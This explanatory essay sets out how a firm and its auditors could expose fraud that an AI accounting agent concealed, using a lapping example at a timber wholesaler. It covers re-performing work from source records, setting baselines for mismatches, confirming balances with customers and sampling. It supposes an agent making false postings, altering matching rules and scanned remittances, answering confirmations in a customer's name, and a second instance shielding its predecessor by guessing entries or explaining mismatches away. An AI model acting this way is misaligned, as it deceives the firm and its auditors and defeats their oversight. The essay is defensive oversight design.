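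Someone re-performing the work starts from bank statements, remittance advices and invoices and never sees the predecessor's entries, whereas a stand-in after a handover carries on from yesterday's balances, including any false ones. The starting point matters because, according to the international standard, testing the debts a company recorded does not reveal the ones it left out. An auditor who suspects omissions has to start from evidence such as unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements.

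### Posting the same payments again

Suppose a manager at the timber wholesaler pocketed Alder's cheque on 2 March, and an AI agent then made the false postings that hid the theft. By the evening of 13 April, the bank has received $1,000 each from Birch, Corran and Dale. The wholesaler gives a fresh instance the invoices, the remittance advices, the bank statement and opening balances that its auditors have checked. The instance credits each payment to the customer who sent it.

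| Customer | Owes, according to the existing ledger | Owes, according to the re-performed ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | $0 | $1,000 |
| Birch | $0 | $0 |
| Corran | $0 | $0 |
| Dale | $1,000 | $0 |
| Total | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The totals agree, but a program that compares balances finds two differences, at Alder and Dale. One that compares individual postings finds three, because the agent credited Birch's money to Alder, Corran's to Birch and Dale's to Corran. The new ledger also returns the debt to Alder's account, where the chain began.

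The comparison doesn't depend on how often the fraud needs tending. If customers see their accounts only once a quarter, a two-week absence exposes little, but re-performing the quarter's work can reveal every false posting in it. Re-performance can also expose some frauds that need no tending. If the agent had ended the scheme by issuing Dale an unjustified credit memo, the re-performer would find no document to support the credit and would not issue it, so the two ledgers would differ.

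The wholesaler should start re-performing from the last date on which somebody checked the balances against outside evidence. If it re-performs only April and takes the end-of-March balances from the existing ledger, the new ledger will start with Corran's false debt. The program will still flag the posting of 13 April, but the trail will lead to Corran instead of Alder. A single misposted payment from February would stay hidden.

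### Why disposition matters less, and where it returns

A stand-in has to notice a problem and be willing to report it, while a re-performer only has to credit Birch's payment to Birch. The re-performer may never learn that another agent handled the payment differently, but the program lists the mismatch whether or not any agent would have mentioned it.

Let q be the probability that the re-performer happens to repeat a given false posting. If these repetitions are independent, a scheme with m false postings produces at least one mismatch with probability

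1 − qᵐ.

Even if q were 0.9, fifty false postings would produce at least one mismatch more than 99% of the time. In the earlier example, copies that shared a reluctance to report exposed the scheme at most 30% of the time, however many there were.

But re-performing the work is not an independent check if both agents follow the same bad rule. Suppose the old agent changed the wholesaler's matching rules so that each payment clears the oldest debt on any customer's account. If the firm gives those rules to the re-performer, both ledgers will contain the same false postings and the program that compares them will find no differences. The rules should come from a policy that a person has approved, not from the old agent's files.

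A model inclined to protect its predecessor could also try to guess the existing ledger's contents and match them. This is hard with lapping. If the old agent covered five gaps a day with five of the eight payments that arrived, it could have paired them in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 6,720 ways. An obvious rule, such as covering the oldest gap with the day's first payment, would be much easier to guess, perhaps especially for a copy of the same model. The firm can make guessing harder by leaving old reminders out of the source records it supplies, because the reminders show which customers were listed as late in the ledger.

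After the program lists the mismatches, somebody has to decide what each one means, so the reviewer's disposition matters again. Another instance of the same model may explain them away. In *FinBalance*, some models became worse at spotting contradictions after seeing how far their totals were out. The researchers' explanation is that the figures pushed the models to reconcile the documents instead of questioning them. The PCAOB expects an auditor who finds two conflicting pieces of evidence to resolve the conflict and consider what it means for the rest of the audit. The wholesaler should send the list directly to its auditors and not let the re-performer revise its own ledger after seeing the differences.

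The method fails if the agent under review controls the source records. An agent that both scans the post and enters payments could change the name on a remittance advice from Birch to Alder. The re-performer would then credit Alder too, and the two ledgers would agree. The paper original might not be available to reveal the change. IAASA notes that some organisations discard documents after scanning them and that some electronic files can't be recovered later.

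When a company gives its auditors electronic information that came from outside, the PCAOB expects the auditors to find out how the company received and stored it. They must also test the information for changes or test the controls that protect it. The wholesaler can make this easier by having the bank deliver its statements to storage that the agent can read but not alter, and by having someone other than the agent do the scanning.

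### What the source records can't show

If an employee pockets the money from a cash sale and never records it, there is no source record to re-perform the work from. But in Alder's case the invoice survives, so the re-performed ledger at least shows a debt that somebody can ask about.

Re-performing the work from source records won't reveal that a record is forged if the forgery looks genuine. If a purchasing manager invents a supplier and submits a convincing invoice, the old agent and the re-performer will both post it. Auditors have the same difficulty, and the PCAOB doesn't expect them to be experts in authenticating documents, although they must follow up signs that one is false. Azim's fictitious loans would have been easier to catch because the bank had no supporting documents for them.

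Some entries depend on judgement. If Corran disputes a delivery, one honest accountant may reduce the debt by $200 and another by $400. A mismatch in such an entry therefore does not show that either accountant did anything wrong.

Two models can also agree on a wrong judgement. In the accounting test by Benchek and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1, which come from different companies, posted the same incorrect cost variance because both took the actual cost from the same source. A program comparing those entries would have reported no difference.

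### How accurately agents redo accounting work

*FinBalance* is the closest test to re-performance, because the models had to work from source documents. An ordinary program then computed a balance sheet from each model's entries. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with entries that produced the correct balance sheet 55% of the time.

The models were often much worse at adding up their entries than at making them. DeepSeek Chat's entries implied the correct balance sheet 47% of the time, but it reported the correct balance sheet only 7% of the time. A firm should therefore have the re-performer produce only the entries and use a program to calculate the balances.

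Accuracy was much lower on harder records. In follow-up tests on a smaller set of records, Gemini 3 Flash's entries implied the correct balance sheet for all 24 of the simplest records and for 46% of the hardest, which combined complications such as foreign currency and deferred tax. Crediting a customer's payment is closer in difficulty to the simplest records. When a payment notice divided money among invoices in a way that could not reconcile, the six models identified the fault in 85% of 60 attempts.

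Their use of evidence was weaker. In the follow-up set, when Gemini 3 Flash got an entry's account and amount right, it still cited the wrong supporting documents 52% of the time. An auditor who opened the cited document to investigate a mismatch would often have the wrong one. The documents were also synthetic, with clean text. Real records could be harder to work with because of missing pages and poor scans.

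Benchek and colleagues tested models on fuller tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 59.4% of the criteria on reconciliation tasks and 51.0% on schedules and accruals, which call for more judgement. In one published example, Muse Spark 1.1 had to check how a law firm accounted for costs it had paid for clients. The ledger and the supporting schedule both showed zero, so the model concluded that no adjustment was necessary. It missed $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees that the firm had recorded in the wrong account.

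Human experts did far better on the consistency check. They did 20 of the tasks from scratch and differed from the reference answers on 3 of 276 criteria, all in one task. This suggests that most of the tasks have one defensible answer and that reasonable disagreement doesn't explain the models' low scores. But Benchek and colleagues deliberately chose sets of tasks on which leading models did badly, so the scores probably understate how well agents handle routine posting.

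Work from real companies is also difficult for AI models. *FINCH* (2025) drew 172 finance and accounting assignments from companies' emails and spreadsheets. GPT 5.1 Pro spent an average of 16.8 minutes on each assignment and passed 38.4% of them.

These three tests measure how well agents do accounting work. They don't measure how well a second ledger exposes what another agent hid, whether a re-performer would try to guess its predecessor's entries, or how often it would guess correctly. Benchek and colleagues left out all audit work and removed 24 tasks in which the model was meant to refuse or ask for clarification, as a re-performer would need to do with an illegible remittance advice.

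### Setting a baseline with clean work

Two honest runs of the same model can produce different ledgers. Claude Fable 5 completed 9.5% of Benchek and colleagues' tasks perfectly on a typical attempt. Over eight attempts, it completed 20.1% of the tasks perfectly at least once, but only 1.9% all eight times. The three figures would have been equal if its runs had never varied.

A firm needs to know how many mismatches to expect when nobody has hidden anything, which it can learn by re-running work it knows to be clean. The wholesaler might choose a month in which people have checked every posting against the source records and confirmed the balances with customers. A month without complaints isn't enough, because a carefully maintained fraud produces none. The wholesaler then has several fresh instances re-perform the month, using the model and instructions it plans to use, and counts the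 mismatches in each run.

Suppose the month has 160 payments, eight on each of 20 working days, and the clean runs average three mismatches. If mismatches occur independently, only about 1% of clean months will have eight or more. The $50,000 lapping scheme, with about 100 false postings a month, would be obvious. A scheme with one gap needs only about two false postings a month, which would raise the expected count from three to five. That would be hard to detect, because about 18% of clean months have five or more mismatches.

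Repeating the run makes small schemes easier to find. Three mismatches in 160 postings is an error rate of about 1.9%, so if errors fell at random, the chance of all three runs getting a given posting wrong would be about 0.0007%. But a false posting in the existing ledger should conflict with nearly every run, so the auditors can start with the mismatches that appear in all three.

Errors aren't entirely random, though. If one payment covers parts of three invoices, the model may get it wrong every time. The wholesaler should therefore count repeated mismatches in the clean month as well, and list the kinds of payment that cause them. It shouldn't dismiss every mismatch involving those kinds of payment, because an agent could hide a false posting among them.

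Firms without a clean month could begin with artificial records. *FinBalance* includes a program that builds a consistent set of documents and can then introduce a single contradiction, so a firm could measure both false alarms and missed faults. A baseline from such tidy documents will probably be lower than one from the firm's own files. The firm has to measure either baseline again whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

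### Checking with customers and the bank

Re-performing the work from source records moves the $1,000 debt from Dale's account to Alder's. It can't show that Alder has paid, because the manager destroyed the evidence, but Alder can show that the payment was made.

Auditors call this confirmation, which means getting a written reply directly from a third party. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, auditors should seek confirmation of cash and of money that customers owe, or look directly at records that a knowledgeable outsider keeps. For money that customers owe, they may use other evidence if experience suggests that neither method is feasible. The auditor could view the wholesaler's account on the bank's own secure website instead of relying on a statement that the agent supplied.

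If asked on the evening of 13 April, all four customers would reply that they owe nothing. Both ledgers show a total of $1,000 owing, so the replies would reveal missing money that comparing the totals could not. Re-performance shows the auditors which customers to ask first.

An auditor asking a customer to confirm a balance can state the amount and ask whether the customer agrees, or leave it blank for the customer to fill in. According to the PCAOB, a blank form may give more reliable evidence because the customer can't simply sign it, but the extra effort may mean fewer replies.

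A negative confirmation asks the customer to reply only if something is wrong. It provides much weaker evidence than a request for a reply either way, and the PCAOB doesn't accept it as sufficient by itself. A wrong reminder sent during an agent's absence has much the same weakness, because a customer who ignores it looks the same as one who agrees. Asking every customer to reply removes some of that uncertainty.

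The auditor must choose the customers, send the requests and receive the replies. If the old agent still has access to the wholesaler's inbox, it could answer in Alder's name. Warning signs include a reply from a different address, a missing signature, or no trace of the original request. If a customer replies to the wholesaler instead of the auditor, the auditor has to ask for the reply again.

When a customer doesn't answer, the PCAOB suggests several other checks, such as comparing later receipts with the invoices they pay. This would also expose lapping. If the agent clears Dale's false debt on 27 April with another customer's money, the remittance advice will list that customer's invoice, not Dale's.

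Confirmation fails when the third party is part of the fraud. A supplier that pays kickbacks will confirm that its invoices are genuine. The PCAOB therefore expects auditors to consider anything they know about a third party's motives before relying on its reply.

### Redoing the work daily or by sample

When an employee takes a two-week absence, someone else does their work for about 4% of the working year. Banks seldom require a longer absence, since a person has to cover the post, but a firm could have an AI agent's work redone every night.

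Benchek and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of what re-performing the work would cost. With a limit of $50 a task, Claude Fable 5 spent $32.36 on average and Muse Spark 1.1 spent $5.25, although their scores were within four percentage points. If re-performing one day's payments cost as much as one of these tasks, 250 working days would cost about $8,100 with the first model and $1,300 with the second. In the main test, Claude Fable 5 took 22 minutes on average and Muse Spark 1.1 took 81, but either would finish overnight.

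The auditors' time may cost more than the computing. If the wholesaler has three false alarms a month and each takes half an hour to investigate, its auditors would spend 18 hours a year on them. At the same error rate, a large bank that posts a million payments a month would have nearly 19,000 false alarms in that time. It would have to reduce the error rate or investigate only the mismatches that appear in several runs.

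Random sampling is cheaper. If the firm re-performs a fraction f of postings, the probability of including at least one of m false ones is

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

A 5% sample has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of the 100 false postings that the large lapping scheme makes in a month. A single gap needs about 25 false postings a year, so the chance of sampling at least one over the year is 72%. Sampling may therefore take a long time to pick up a false posting from a small scheme, and it could easily miss a one-off entry.

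The PCAOB gives automation as one reason for an auditor to test every item instead of a sample, and an agent working overnight can feasibly re-perform every simple posting. Sampling suits the steps that need people, such as writing to customers or having an accountant re-post some payments by hand. The accountant's postings would also reveal mistakes that the old agent and the re-performer share. The firm should draw the sample after the agent has finished posting, so that the agent can't confine its false entries to payments that nobody will check.
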